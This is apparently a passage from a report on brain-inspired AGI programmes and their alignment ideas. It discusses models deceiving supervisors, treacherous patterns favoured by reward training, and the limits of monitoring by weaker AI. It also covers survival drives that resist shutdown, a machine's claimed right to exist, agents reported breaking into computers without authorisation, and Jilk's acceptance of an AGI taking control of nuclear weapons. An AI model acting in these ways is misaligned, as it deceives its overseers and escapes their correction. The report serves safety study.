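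Astera is also better placed than most to wait. George told Forbes that start-ups have to worry about the next fundraising round and the demonstration that will drive it, while a philanthropy can concentrate on the research. Byrnes fears that a company that stops to inspect its AGI will lose to a more careless rival. Astera has ten years of funding and doesn't need to make a profit, so a six-month delay would do it relatively little harm. But once Astera publishes a method, a careless rival can use it too, and may not stop to inspect the AGI it builds.

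### Simplex

Astera calls Simplex its largest effort to make AI safer by improving the scientific understanding of intelligence. The group wants a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information internally and how that organisation produces their behaviour. Simplex's founders told Astera in an interview that they want "to solve interpretability all the way".

According to Astera, Simplex has developed a "geometric framework" for finding the internal structures behind a model's abilities. A guessing game helps illustrate how geometry could relate to a network's beliefs. Someone picks one of three bags and draws sweets from it, putting each one back. The first bag is 90% red sweets, the second 50% and the third 10%. Before the first draw, each bag has a probability of 1/3, so the chance of a red sweet is 0.5. If the first sweet is red, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.33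 and 0.07, and the chance that the next one is red rises to 0.71.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one corner for each bag. The point starts in the middle and moves towards the first corner after a red sweet. To predict the colours perfectly, a network would need to track the point's position, at least roughly. Researchers could therefore work out in advance the shape that the possible points form and look for it in the network's activity, without first guessing what any single neuron represents. By 2024, Simplex's founders had found such shapes in small transformers they had trained on sequences from processes with known hidden states.

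This is more principled than searching a network for neurons that happen to respond to some topic, because the theory predicts what should be there. But the researchers know how many bags there are, and nobody has a comparable list of the hidden states behind human conversation or a busy hospital ward. Simplex is building tools for "unsupervised discovery", which would presumably look for structure without such a list. It is also extending its methods to the most advanced models. Astera gives no figures for how well this works so far.

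If it does work, an inspector might be able to tell that a model believes nobody is watching it, but would also want to know what the model intends to do in that case. In the sweets game, the triangle shows what the network expects but not whether it prefers red or green sweets. Simplex is aiming for a theory of how structure drives behaviour, which would have to cover preferences too.

Simplex's work also doesn't depend on the rest of Astera's programme. The most advanced models today are mostly transformers, the design that McCaleb and George doubt will lead to AGI. Simplex is a sensible hedge because it could make language models safer even if George's approach fails. It is less clear how much Simplex will help if he succeeds. His division wants to build agents that learn continuously from experience, and continuous learning is one of Byrnes's reasons for not relying on interpretability.

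Astera could start to find out fairly soon. George's first systems will probably be small and harmless, and Simplex could try to predict their behaviour from their internal structure, once right after training and again after they have spent a week learning on their own.

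## Which other brain-inspired programmes have worked on alignment?

At Astera, the people who study an AGI's motives and the people who try to build one work in separate parts of the institute. In some other programmes, one person has led both jobs or the same researchers have done both. This gave their safety work a better chance of affecting what they built, though there are clear signs that it did in only one of them.

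### Leabra and the sociable machine

The 2020 survey based its safety rating for Leabra, Randall O'Reilly's detailed model of how the brain learns, on *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), which O'Reilly wrote with David Jilk, Seth Herd and a fourth researcher, Read. In the title, "neuromorphic" means any AGI that engineers build by imitating the essential computations of human thought, though the word often refers to chips.

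Safety researchers often warn against assuming that a machine will think like a person. Jilk and colleagues argue that a neuromorphic AGI is an exception, and that people should reason about its behaviour in human terms. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) explain in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that this idea is attractive because people already know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training.

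The paper's main suggestion, which contradicts Jeff Hawkins, is that drives which promote social interaction may be essential for a machine to develop its abilities, as well as a way to make it friendly. A baby, for instance, practises speech on people partly because it wants their attention. If a machine needs such drives too, engineers can't leave them out and keep its intelligence. Language models have since learned to write without any obvious wish for company, which weakens the argument, although they learned from text by people who did have that wish.

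According to an unofficial online summary of the paper, Jilk and colleagues also proposed drives for caregiving and cooperation, rewards that shrink once the machine has received enough of them, and an upbringing with good human examples. The shrinking rewards resemble the bounded needs that Roland Pihlakas recommends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued that copying the brain could be less safe than other approaches. In Everitt and colleagues' summary, even an exact copy of a decent person might behave worse in new surroundings and with new abilities, and a looser copy might also lose the original's safeguards. Jilk and colleagues replied that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any type of AGI. That is a good answer to someone who has a proof for a rival design, but it does less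 to address the worry about loose copies, because a machine can be both hard to verify and unusually dangerous.

Herd also planned to test how stable brain-like motives are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research* describes the project, for which the nonprofit recommended a $98,400 grant. The project concerned two kinds of change that learning might cause. A care robot would show "motivational drift" if it started out wanting patients to have enough water and ended up wanting a full jug. It would show "representational drift" if its concept of a patient shrank to people lying in bed, so that it ignored anyone who got up. Steven Byrnes later found a similar weakness in Yann LeCun's design, where the world model keeps learning but the intrinsic cost stays fixed.

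In the project's first year, Herd and Jilk concluded that neuroscientists understand mammals' motivational system fairly well, so AGI developers might plausibly copy it. They added that most safety research assumes a machine that maximises a goal, which mammals don't do. They postponed the computer experiments to the following two years. In 2019, the four researchers published a chapter called "Goal Change in Intelligent Agents".

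None of this seems to have changed what O'Reilly's group built. The drift project used a model that researchers were already developing to study human decisions, and tested it in a highly simplified environment. The project could have revealed a fault in brain-like motives, but nobody had designed the model to be safer.

### Where Herd and Jilk disagree

Herd and Jilk have since drawn nearly opposite conclusions about what an AGI should want. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk's essay for a prize competition, proposes copying the human mind throughout and raising the machine like a child in a caring home. He says people can't know what goals it would end up with, just as parents can't know what their children will want as adults. The best people could hope for, in his view, is that it would want to preserve humanity as its creator.

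This is quite different from alignment in the usual sense, because the machine would pursue what its designers intended only if it came to agree with them as it developed. Jilk also expects it to take control of nuclear weapons and, to some degree, of human institutions. He thinks people may have to get used to that, because otherwise they will probably destroy themselves.

Jilk's evidence for this includes Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, which adds up to 54% by 2100. At that rate, waiting ten years to study alignment would carry a 9.6% chance of nuclear war. The wait would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an AGI catastrophe by more than 9.6 percentage points, assuming the two would be equally bad. So the case for hurrying depends on how much ten years of research could reduce that chance, which Jilk doesn't estimate.

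Byrnes replied on the essay's page that the next step should be to work out how human social instincts operate, which he was already trying to do. Another reader thought small errors could be disastrous, since a machine might closely resemble a human mind and still be paranoid. The reader added that a machine that thinks far faster than anyone around it would be much harder to remove from a laboratory than a dangerous colleague.

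Herd now wants a machine with hardly any goals of its own. He still relies on his knowledge of the brain, but he uses it to work out what language models lack. He compares them to people who can't remember their own experiences and have little ability to plan or control themselves. Developers could add those abilities and perhaps reach AGI. He would make following instructions the system's central goal and use little or no reinforcement learning to align it.

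If one of Hawkins's construction robots pursued only its latest instruction, to build a habitat, it might block the radio so that nobody could tell it to stop. Herd says a machine would have to put new instructions ahead of old ones and also take account of instructions that people might give later. A robot that did both would have a reason to keep the radio working.

His reasons for the change are partly practical. In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023), he argues that most developers would probably adopt an alignment method voluntarily if its "tax", the added burden of using it, was low enough. He also thinks other routes to AGI would be harder to align because the machines wouldn't "think" in English. This departs from the 2017 paper, which treated human-like drives as a promising source of safety. Herd isn't confident in his new position, though, and puts humanity's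 long-term chances at around 50%. He says he would shut down all AGI development if it were up to him.

### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative uses the layout of the entire brain, not just the neocortex, as its guide. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, the initiative's chair, Yamakawa (2021), argues that AGI developers face too many possible designs and can narrow the search by considering only those that resemble a brain.

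If a designer faces 20 choices with four options each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible designs. If the brain's anatomy settles ten of those choices, about a million designs remain. This is mainly an argument about speed, and the paper's subtitle is about accelerating the development of AGI.

The same narrowing could support the Initiative's claim that a human-like AGI is a relatively safe choice. A brain-like layout would give inspectors some idea where to look, but it wouldn't determine which events should trigger a reward. Engineers could give two machines the same layout and reward one for comforting people and the other for upsetting them. Because the Initiative's plan covers the whole brain, its engineers will also have to decide what the machine's counterpart of the hypothalamus should do, a decision Hawkins hoped to avoid.

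The Initiative has been clearer about its hopes for coexistence than about its methods. In *Understanding AGI*, a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa describes the Initiative's vision of a world where AI exists in harmony with humanity. He wants human-friendly AGI to be a public good, and the Initiative promotes open development. Openness could help prevent one company from keeping the benefits, a concern that the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *The Future of AI* also raises. But it wouldn't make the machine friendly, and anyone who copied an open design could change its rewards.

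*The Future of AI* also gives 2030 as the target for completing a human-like AGI. That is four years away, so a programme working to that date would need to decide soon what motives the machine should have.

One example of what the Initiative has rewarded so far is the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents took tests inspired by animal intelligence. The Initiative promoted it in 2019, according to a presentation by Arakawa (2019), who worked there. The organisers came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Britain. Of the $32,000 in prizes, $4,000 was for the most biologically plausible entry, regardless of what goals the agent had learned.

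The Initiative's strongest link to alignment research is Yamakawa, who, according to his profile, is a director of Japan's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) and a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo. Few people who lead a brain-inspired programme also help to run an alignment organisation, and he is well placed to bring alignment researchers' objections to the engineers. But the Initiative's case for its architecture would be much the same if nobody worried about safety, so the architecture is weak evidence that safety work has changed what the Initiative builds.

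### Yi Zeng and "super co-alignment"

Yi Zeng leads the brain-inspired AI group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and also belongs to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Ten of the 16 people who wrote his 2025 proposal work in that group, and six of those ten also belong to the institute.

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that people may be unable to supervise a machine much cleverer than they are. Researchers have tried using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, but a strong system might deceive its supervisor. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose combining outside oversight with motives inside the machine.

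For oversight, the paper proposes automated tests that would find where a system's values differ from people's, trace the cause and correct it. People would keep the final decision, and the safeguards would change as the system grew more capable. These are goals for future tools, and the paper reports no tests of its own.

The motives would develop in stages:

1. The machine acquires a sense of self, which includes awareness of its body, its abilities and the effects of its actions on others.
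2. It learns to distinguish itself from others and infer what they think, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
3. It comes to share their feelings and treat their interests as its own.
4. It forms moral intuitions and later reasons about them.

Zeng and colleagues model this on an account of human morality in which mammals' care for their young gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They want to start while people can still control AI, and they compare the process to teaching a child.

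They give a good reason for combining oversight with empathy. A machine that understands people's thoughts can work out what they want, but it can also use that skill to deceive them. Oversight would set fixed limits and settle moral dilemmas, and empathy would help where the rules had gaps.

The third step, where the machine starts to care, is the hard one. Yoshida and Man's agents took that step only because the researchers made a partner's needs part of the agents' reward. Zeng and colleagues mention agents that put others first when interests conflict, including those in their own group's empathy simulations. Those agents are early evidence that the approach can work in small settings, but they are far too simple to show that a superintelligence would keep caring.

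Zeng and colleagues also want the machine to treat others as it would like to be treated. That rule works best between agents with similar needs. A machine with a backup copy might not mind being switched off for an afternoon, and so might see little harm in sedating a patient for that long.

In the most controversial part of co-alignment, Zeng and colleagues argue that human values must also change, and that people and superintelligent machines should eventually design their shared values together. They see no good reason why such a machine would keep to conventional human values. They also expect it to ask for rights of its own, including privacy and a right to exist.

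Suppose a hospital's superintelligent system decides that patients care too much about privacy, and that cameras in the bathrooms would prevent falls. People could refuse under the oversight part of the plan, but under the co-design part their attitude to privacy might be one of the values that ought to change. Zeng and colleagues say that the machine should remain centred on humans, but they don't give a rule for settling such a dispute. A right to exist would also make it harder to justify shutting the system down. The "shared" values could end up being mostly the machine's own if it is cleverer and more persuasive than the people it negotiates with.

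They admit that superintelligent machines are not guaranteed to live in harmony with people, and say that failure on either side would mean failure overall. In their defence, people may well owe something to machines that matter morally, if such machines appear, but it would be safer to decide whether they do before the machines can influence the decision.

Of these programmes, Zeng's offers the strongest evidence that a group's safety ideas changed what it built. The group built the empathy agents because it wanted machines that care about others, and several people work on both the agents and the proposal. The oversight tools are less connected to the brain, and researchers could use them on any kind of AI.

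### GoodAI and Vicarious

GoodAI, the Czech company that reported a dedicated safety team in 2020, is a borderline case because it aimed at human-level AI but wasn't among the projects in the 2020 survey that clearly took the brain as their guide. It is still a useful comparison because its founder, Marek Rosa, took an early interest in safety. Rosa, who made his money from video games, started the company in 2014 with $10 million of his own. In *AI Race Avoidance*, Rosa (2017) wrote that safety had to be at the top of the agenda.

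Much of GoodAI's public work concerned the danger that developers would neglect safety in a race to build AGI first. *AI Race Avoidance* (2017) summarises a workshop at GoodAI's Prague office, where staff and a researcher from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk mapped out how such a race might unfold. In January 2018, GoodAI opened a public competition for ideas on how to avoid such a race. Its advisers included Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Rosa, 2018). An AGI workshop's participant list, published by the Foresight Institute (2020), includes two GoodAI employees and researchers from several safety organisations.

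Rosa was also working on an AI architecture based on recursive self-improvement, the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Many safety researchers consider such a system one of the most dangerous things to build. The workshop and the competition were about how organisations behave, so his engineers wouldn't have learned from them how to control it. The safety team could have worked on that, but its existence alone doesn't show whether it influenced the design. In a later profile, Rosa says he now concentrates on games, AI characters and autonomous agents, including swarms of drones.

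Vicarious had less documented contact with safety researchers. Its clearest link is the open letter on research priorities that Dileep George mentioned in 2016. A podcast summary from Metis Strategy says that Vicarious had decided to put social good ahead of investors' returns, and that co-founder Scott Phoenix discussed AI's potential benefits and dangers. The decision could have helped Vicarious delay a dangerous product. But such a commitment depends on the founders keeping control of the company, and Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022.

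### New proposals in 2025

David Hanson's *Sentience Quest* (2025) describes an open-source effort to build machines with drives for survival, social bonding and curiosity. Each machine would remember its life as a series of structured stories, which are meant to make it more transparent. An inspector could read them, as an engineer could read the ward robot's log in the active inference example. But the machine might remember its life in a flattering way, as people often do, so the stories would need checking against an independent record. The survival drive would also give the machine a reason to resist shutdown, as in Mark Solms's design.

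*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that people should base their expectations of AGI safety on the general intelligence found in animals, especially humans. This would probably make those expectations more realistic. For example, people trust a trained guide dog without proof that it will always behave. But they also limit what they trust it with, and nobody has lived with an animal much cleverer than humans.

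A third paper, *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), is more sceptical of what engineers can do with a reward function. It argues that homeostatic rewards capture only half of what motivates living things, because the other half depends on the system's physics as well as its software. If so, a simulation of hunger would leave out an important part of motivation. The practical test would still be whether adding the missing half made a machine treat people better.

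Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* funds experiments with such ideas, including brain-aligned models, simplified brain emulations and interpretability tools inspired by biology. However, the institute is changing the programme's focus and plans to fund only a few projects in the next round. The institute justifies the grant by calling the brain the only working general intelligence that stays aligned with human values. This argument is slightly circular because human values come from human brains. How reliably people look after each other's interests matters more, and their record on that is mixed.

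### Interested leaders and patient money

In each of the four programmes with the most safety work, at least one senior person took a personal interest in the risks. Herd, Yamakawa, Zeng and Rosa all did so while their programmes were far from building a dangerous machine. Most of their funding also came from people who didn't need a quick profit. Herd had a charitable grant, the Initiative is a nonprofit, a Beijing science programme supported Zeng's proposal, and Rosa paid for GoodAI himself.

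This pattern comes from a few programmes chosen because they had done some safety work, so it can't show what caused that work. The Thousand Brains Project is also a nonprofit and the Human Brain Project had public funding, yet neither is known for alignment research. The leader's interest may matter more than the source of funding. If so, the safety work is fragile, because it can end when one person leaves or changes their mind.

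## Is a brain-like route to general AI safer than the alternatives?

A programme whose leader cares about safety can still be working on an unusually dangerous kind of machine, so people who fund or regulate AI research also need to know how brain-like designs compare with what developers would build instead. Estimates of the risk differ partly because people have different alternatives in mind. Nick Bostrom compared copies of the brain with AI not based on it, while Steven Byrnes compares brain-like AGI with language models.

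### Copying a whole brain or part of one

*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his reasons for thinking that a full brain emulation might be safer than other AI. People already know a lot about how human minds perform, and an emulation might inherit human values. The change to superhuman machines might also be slower, which could make it easier to control.

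Bostrom doubted all of these advantages. Once someone modifies an emulation, perhaps so that it never gets bored, experience with ordinary people becomes a poorer guide to what it will do. Engineers could also design other kinds of AI carefully so that people understand them. Inheriting human values is a mixed benefit, because people are often not very nice.

An emulation might also need more detail to preserve a person's values than to do useful work, so a partial copy could have human abilities without human values. Suppose engineers copy a bookkeeper, and the copy keeps perfect accounts but lacks the original's reluctance to steal. Its owners would have little commercial reason to improve it until they discovered a theft.

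Research on emulation might also produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without reproducing anyone's mind, before it produces an emulation. To copy a brain, researchers have to learn how brains work, and other people could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI. Bostrom thought it would probably be bad if this kind of AI came first. Even if emulation came first, people or emulations might later build other AI, which would bring a second period of danger. He expected that period to be less explosive, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous.

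Some invented numbers show how easily the ranking can change. Suppose that going straight to other AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries an 8% risk and the later move to other AI carries a 10% risk. The emulation route is then safer, with a total risk of about 17%. But if neuromorphic AI carries a 30% risk, emulation research becomes the more dangerous choice when its chance of producing neuromorphic AI first exceeds about 22%.

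Part of Bostrom's comparison is out of date. He thought engineers could design AI to be understandable, but developers now train the leading models on huge amounts of data and then struggle to interpret them. His worry about research on emulation has held up better.

Byrnes explains a similar worry in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. Connectomics is the mapping of connections between neurons. He would like emulation to arrive before AGI but thinks this is unlikely, because a wiring map leaves out a lot that may matter, such as chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. Researchers can't simulate everything inside every cell, so they have to understand which details are essential. He thinks that by then they would know enough to build a brain-like AGI, and that somebody presumably would.

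Byrnes thinks that if a complete map of a human brain were made early, brain emulation might arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AGI, or even a few years before it with secrecy and luck. He also lists reasons why emulation could still take years longer. For example, an adult's brain has learned to control a particular body and might cope badly with a different one.

Since the main brain-inspired programmes aren't pursuing emulation, Bostrom's doubts about partial copies apply to them more than his hopes for whole ones.

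### Imitating people or learning from rewards

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that language models seem fairly nice on the whole, and he accepts this as evidence about those models. But he expects a brain-like AGI to be ruthless by default, because its behaviour would come from a different source.

A language model first learns to predict text, and it writes what it predicts. If nurses in its training text usually reassure frightened patients, the model will tend to write something reassuring in a similar scene, whether or not it has any goals. People imitate each other less directly. Someone who watches a nurse learns that reassurance calms patients, but whether they copy the nurse depends on what they want. Byrnes points out that people are more likely to start skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if they despise the skateboarder.

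A brain-like care robot could learn the same fact from the nurse. It might then reassure patients for their own good, or to keep them quiet while it did something they would object to. Its reason would depend on the desires it had acquired from its rewards. Byrnes thinks people find such indifference hard to imagine because their own social instincts make them want to fit in.

He attributes 99% of language models' competent behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with rough numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might have a 1 in 10^50 chance of producing it. Learning from text raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and rewards for verifiably correct answers raise it to 30%. The total improvement is about 49.5 factors of ten, and learning from text accounts for 47 of them, or about 95%.

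By the same measure, though, later training that raised the rate of a dangerous behaviour from 0.1% to 30% would count as a minor change. So the share of a model's competence that comes from imitation is a poor guide to how safely it will behave.

Byrnes addresses this problem with three pie charts that show how training could make a model more dangerous. Some made-up numbers illustrate his reasoning. Suppose a model has 100 patterns of behaviour after learning from text. In 60 of them it is nice and stays nice, in 3 it is nice until it has a chance to do harm, and in 37 it is rude or incoherent. Developers then train it to be nice, which removes the 37. But they can't distinguish the 3 from the 60, so the ratio between those two groups stays at 20 to 1.

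Next, developers reward the model for succeeding at hard tasks. If the treacherous patterns succeed twice as often because they cheat, each round of training halves the ratio of other patterns to treacherous ones, and after five rounds the treacherous patterns are in the majority. Real training may not favour cheating this strongly. Byrnes expects developers to fix the faulty tasks that rewarded it, though he doesn't know whether they can remove the effect completely.

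He thinks a brain-like AGI would start without any of the 60 unless its reward function made kindness seem good in itself. He also doubts that developers could make it nice with the feedback they use on language models, which is meant to change a model only slightly. If they train a language model too hard for a high score, it may find a meaningless answer that scores well, such as the word "bean" over and over. This is harmless because the model has become less capable. A brain-like AGI would have to learn its skills from rewards, so the strong training that led it to loopholes would also make it competent enough to exploit them.

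Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the post that many safety techniques would carry over to a new kind of AI. He mentioned training on human feedback, interpretability, and control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI can do. He also expected developers to use language models as components of any new design.

Byrnes doubts at least one popular technique, in which weaker but trusted AI systems supervise a stronger one. Suppose the stronger system has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor that checks one decision in every thousand can't judge that decision without knowing most of what the stronger system has learned. If the supervisor learns all that, its own motives may change. This objection is weaker for simpler controls, such as a rule that a person must approve every payment.

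A comment on the companion post, *Foom & Doom 1*, suggests modifying a brain-like algorithm to learn much more by imitation than people do, using about 10^26 calculations to train it on the best data. The commenter was discussing how suddenly such AI might improve, but the modified system might also pick up some ordinary decency from people. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that imitation's safety benefits come with a limit on what a system can work out beyond existing human knowledge. If learning from rewards took the modified system past that limit, it might also weaken that decency.

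Byrnes doesn't recommend language models as a safe route to AGI either. He doubts they can reach it, and says in *Foom & Doom 1* that this is the basic reason he disagrees with most safety researchers. If he is wrong, he expects them to become AGI through much more training on rewards and through continuous learning, the same features that worry him in brain-like designs. They might also invent brain-like AGI. So his argument favours the language models of 2025 over a brain-like AGI, but gives much less reason to prefer the models that might one day reach AGI.

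In 2026, AI companies reported that agents built from language models had taken serious actions without authorisation, including breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. Learning from human text was therefore not enough to make these agents obedient. The incidents fit Byrnes's prediction that training on rewards would erode ordinary obedience, but they don't show that such training was the cause, since developers had also given these agents more tools and freedom than earlier models. They also don't show that a brain-like agent would have behaved better, because nobody has yet built one with comparable abilities.

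### What brain-like machines might do better

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* presents several advantages of learning from the brain. One is that human perception is hard to fool. A change too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition program mistake a photograph of a chihuahua for a microwave. People also cope well with new combinations of familiar things, so someone who has never seen a pink elephant will still recognise one.

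A brain-like AI could prevent accidents if it learned from as few examples as people do. The developers of a self-driving car can't collect examples of every situation, such as a child running into the road in a snowstorm while the traffic lights are broken. A car that needed fewer examples might handle such cases better. An AI that shared people's concepts might also interpret instructions more sensibly. For instance, a hospital robot told to keep the ward quiet at night should know not to switch off the alarms.

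Ordinary AI does not necessarily become more human-like as it improves. According to the roadmap, some image-recognition programs have become less like the brain as they have become more accurate. But language models already understand many instructions in a common-sense way, so sharing human concepts may give brain-like AI less of an advantage over them than over other kinds of AI.

Better perception and faster learning would help a machine pursue bad goals as well as good ones. For giving a machine good motives, the brain is a useful model mainly because it has social instincts that engineers could study and perhaps copy.

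Byrnes shares some of this hope. Evolution shaped people's behaviour only indirectly, through their drives. Engineers would write a machine's drives themselves, which he thinks is probably an improvement. He also believes that the human genome specifies compassion and the wish to follow norms in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. That would be a realistic target for engineers, but the figure is a guess, and nobody has written the code.

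People are an imperfect model for a safe machine. In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They propose copying good features, such as robust perception and cooperation, and leaving out known faults. Separating the two may be difficult if the same brain circuits produce both, as Byrnes suspects is true of sympathy and spite.

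*Bounded Alignment* compares AGI that resembles living agents with AGI under nearly complete human control, and argues that the second is impossible even in principle. It says the best we can expect is behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many machines there are. Someone who makes 100 decisions a day, of which 99.99% are acceptable, makes one unacceptable decision every 100 days, and most employers would be happy with that. A million copies of a machine with the same record would make 10,000 unacceptable decisions a day, and some of them could be serious.

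### Eight routes from neuroscience to safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* is also the most systematic assessment of how neuroscience might make AI safer. Its 15 authors include neuroscientists and AI researchers, and they prefer methods that improve safety without making AI much more capable. They examine eight:

| Route | What researchers would do | What they hope to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Model how animals' senses respond, then copy what makes them reliable | AI that is harder to fool |
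| Virtual animals | Train models on brain activity and behaviour, and give them simulated bodies | Working simulations of animal or human minds |
| Detailed brain simulation | Simulate neurons from maps and recordings | The same, but built from the cells up |
| Cognitive architectures | Scale up mathematical models of human thought | Human-like reasoning that people can check |
| Brain data | Use brain recordings to adjust existing AI | More human-like concepts |
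| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modelled on evolution | Built-in safeguards |
| The brain's reward functions | Work out what the brain learns to achieve | Better goals for AI |
| Interpretability | Apply neuroscience methods to artificial networks | A clearer view of what AI is doing |

Engineers could use some of these methods, including training on brain data and the interpretability tools, on language models. Someone could therefore accept much of the roadmap and still think a brain-like AGI would be more dangerous than a language model.

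Research on the brain's reward functions bears most directly on motives, but the results so far are discouraging. One method is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network best predicts activity in a real brain. If a network trained on one task predicts that activity much better than the others, the brain may have learned to do a similar task.

The roadmap cites a study of people listening to podcasts in English, the only language they spoke. A network trained to predict the next word predicted their brain activity well, but so did one trained to translate German into English. The listeners had presumably not learned to translate German, so a good match can reveal very little about what a brain is trying to do. In vision research, scores on tests of how well networks predict brain activity have hardly improved in six years.

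Human rewards are also hard to identify because people have many of them, and they change with age and circumstances. Researchers understand the rewards for food fairly well, partly because they want to treat obesity. They know much less about affection, parental care and other social rewards, which are the ones alignment researchers most want to copy.

Mineault and colleagues say that some of the most promising routes aren't feasible yet because neuroscientists lack data and tools. The number of neurons that researchers can record electrically doubles about every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. AI computing power therefore grows between 75 and 1,350 times in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double. Their roadmap proposes shortening the doubling time for electrical recordings to two years, but AI computing power would still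 grow faster. The number of neurons that researchers can record with imaging already doubles every 1.6 years.

The roadmap recommends five large projects for the next seven years: better devices for recording from brains, recordings of natural behaviour, virtual animals, detailed models of the circuits behind robust behaviour, and general-purpose AI models of brain activity. It also recommends smaller academic projects on robustness, interpretability and tests of whether AI represents the world as people do.

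None of the five large projects in the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues is specifically about social drives, although in the chapter on reward functions they recommend studying drives that many species share. As they openly say, the projects would also help neuroscience in general. That makes the projects easier to fund, but a group that wanted only to understand the brain might have chosen a very similar list. Mineault and colleagues accept that many of their proposals are speculative, and they want better theories of when and why copying the brain would make AI safer.

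### The steering subsystem as a teacher

In an essay in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who contributed to the roadmap, argues that AI researchers have largely mastered how to arrange a network and how to make it learn from errors, but have paid much less attention to the training signals that determine what it learns to do. In the brain, those signals come from what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, so Marblestone expects neuroscience's most useful lessons for alignment to come from studying it.

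He cites a 2023 study in the journal *Nature*, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if most of the brain's detailed evolved instructions are there. A general-purpose learning system can start out fairly uniform, but the system that trains it must already specify what it should learn. However, these regions also control breathing, hunger and body temperature, so the variety of cells doesn't show how much of the detail concerns social behaviour.

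Songbirds are a clearer example of how the teaching might work. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the song it remembers. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, so it performs the song without correcting it. An inborn urge to copy older birds thus produces detailed rewards for a song the bird wasn't born knowing.

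Engineers would like something similar for kindness, with a simple built-in rule that becomes linked to concepts the machine learns later. But a machine has no example of kindness as precise as the remembered song that a bird compares with its own, note by note.

Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He thinks such research could also help develop an idea from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who finds hope in the way a baby can influence its far more intelligent mother through her maternal instinct. People would be in the baby's position relative to superintelligent machines. Mothers care about their babies but constantly overrule them, so engineers would also have to make the machines respect people's wishes.

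Marblestone expects this research to need very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, so he doesn't claim it will solve alignment soon. Even a perfect account of how people's brains steer them might not apply to a superintelligence. He also accepts that Byrnes's picture has little to offer AI safety if language models can reach AGI without continuous learning or an explicit world model. Faster progress in those models would leave less time for this research to become useful.

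### What to study first and what to publish

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the drives long before the cortex, but he says that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms are working on the cortex instead. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because its structure is more uniform. The cortex is the dangerous half of the problem, and it may be solved first unless people deliberately change their priorities.

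Suppose that at the present rate researchers will understand the cortex in 10 years and the drives in 15. For five years, engineers could build a brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. A tool that doubled the speed of both kinds of research would cut that period to two and a half years, but the period would begin in five years instead of ten. If the tool doubled only the speed of research on drives, researchers would understand the drives two and a half years before the cortex.

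Byrnes thinks connectomics is closer to the second kind of tool. A map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned, and gives only indirect information about how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised inborn circuits, so their wiring should reveal more about what they do. He particularly wants maps of human brains, because people's social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

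His argument depends on how much a map of the cortex would reveal. He has probably read hundreds of papers on neural connections, but he presents his conclusion as an opinion rather than a consensus. A map of the whole brain would also be available to people interested only in the cortex. If they learned more from it than he expects, connectomics would speed up the work he wants to delay.

Research on drives could also make AI more capable. Marblestone says any brain-like AGI would need at least a simple steering subsystem, and Astera's Jed McCaleb thinks transformers lack motivation, among other things.

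Byrnes's distinction between calculating rewards and learning from them could guide decisions about what to publish. Finding the circuit that makes a mouse seek company after time alone could help alignment researchers understand social drives. Discovering how the brain links a reward to a decision made hours earlier could improve almost any learning agent, whatever its goals, so there is more reason to delay publishing it. But some results would be hard to classify. Marblestone points out that the brain also rewards play and exploration, which help an animal learn skills. A paper on how the brain calculates those rewards could make AI more capable without making it kinder.

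Astera makes no such distinction in its promise to release everything it funds. But secrecy prevents outside checks, and it delays a discovery only until somebody else makes it. If another laboratory is six months behind, withholding a learning rule gains at most six months, and perhaps less if employees change jobs or talk. If nobody else is close, withholding the rule could give alignment researchers several more years, provided someone funds their work.
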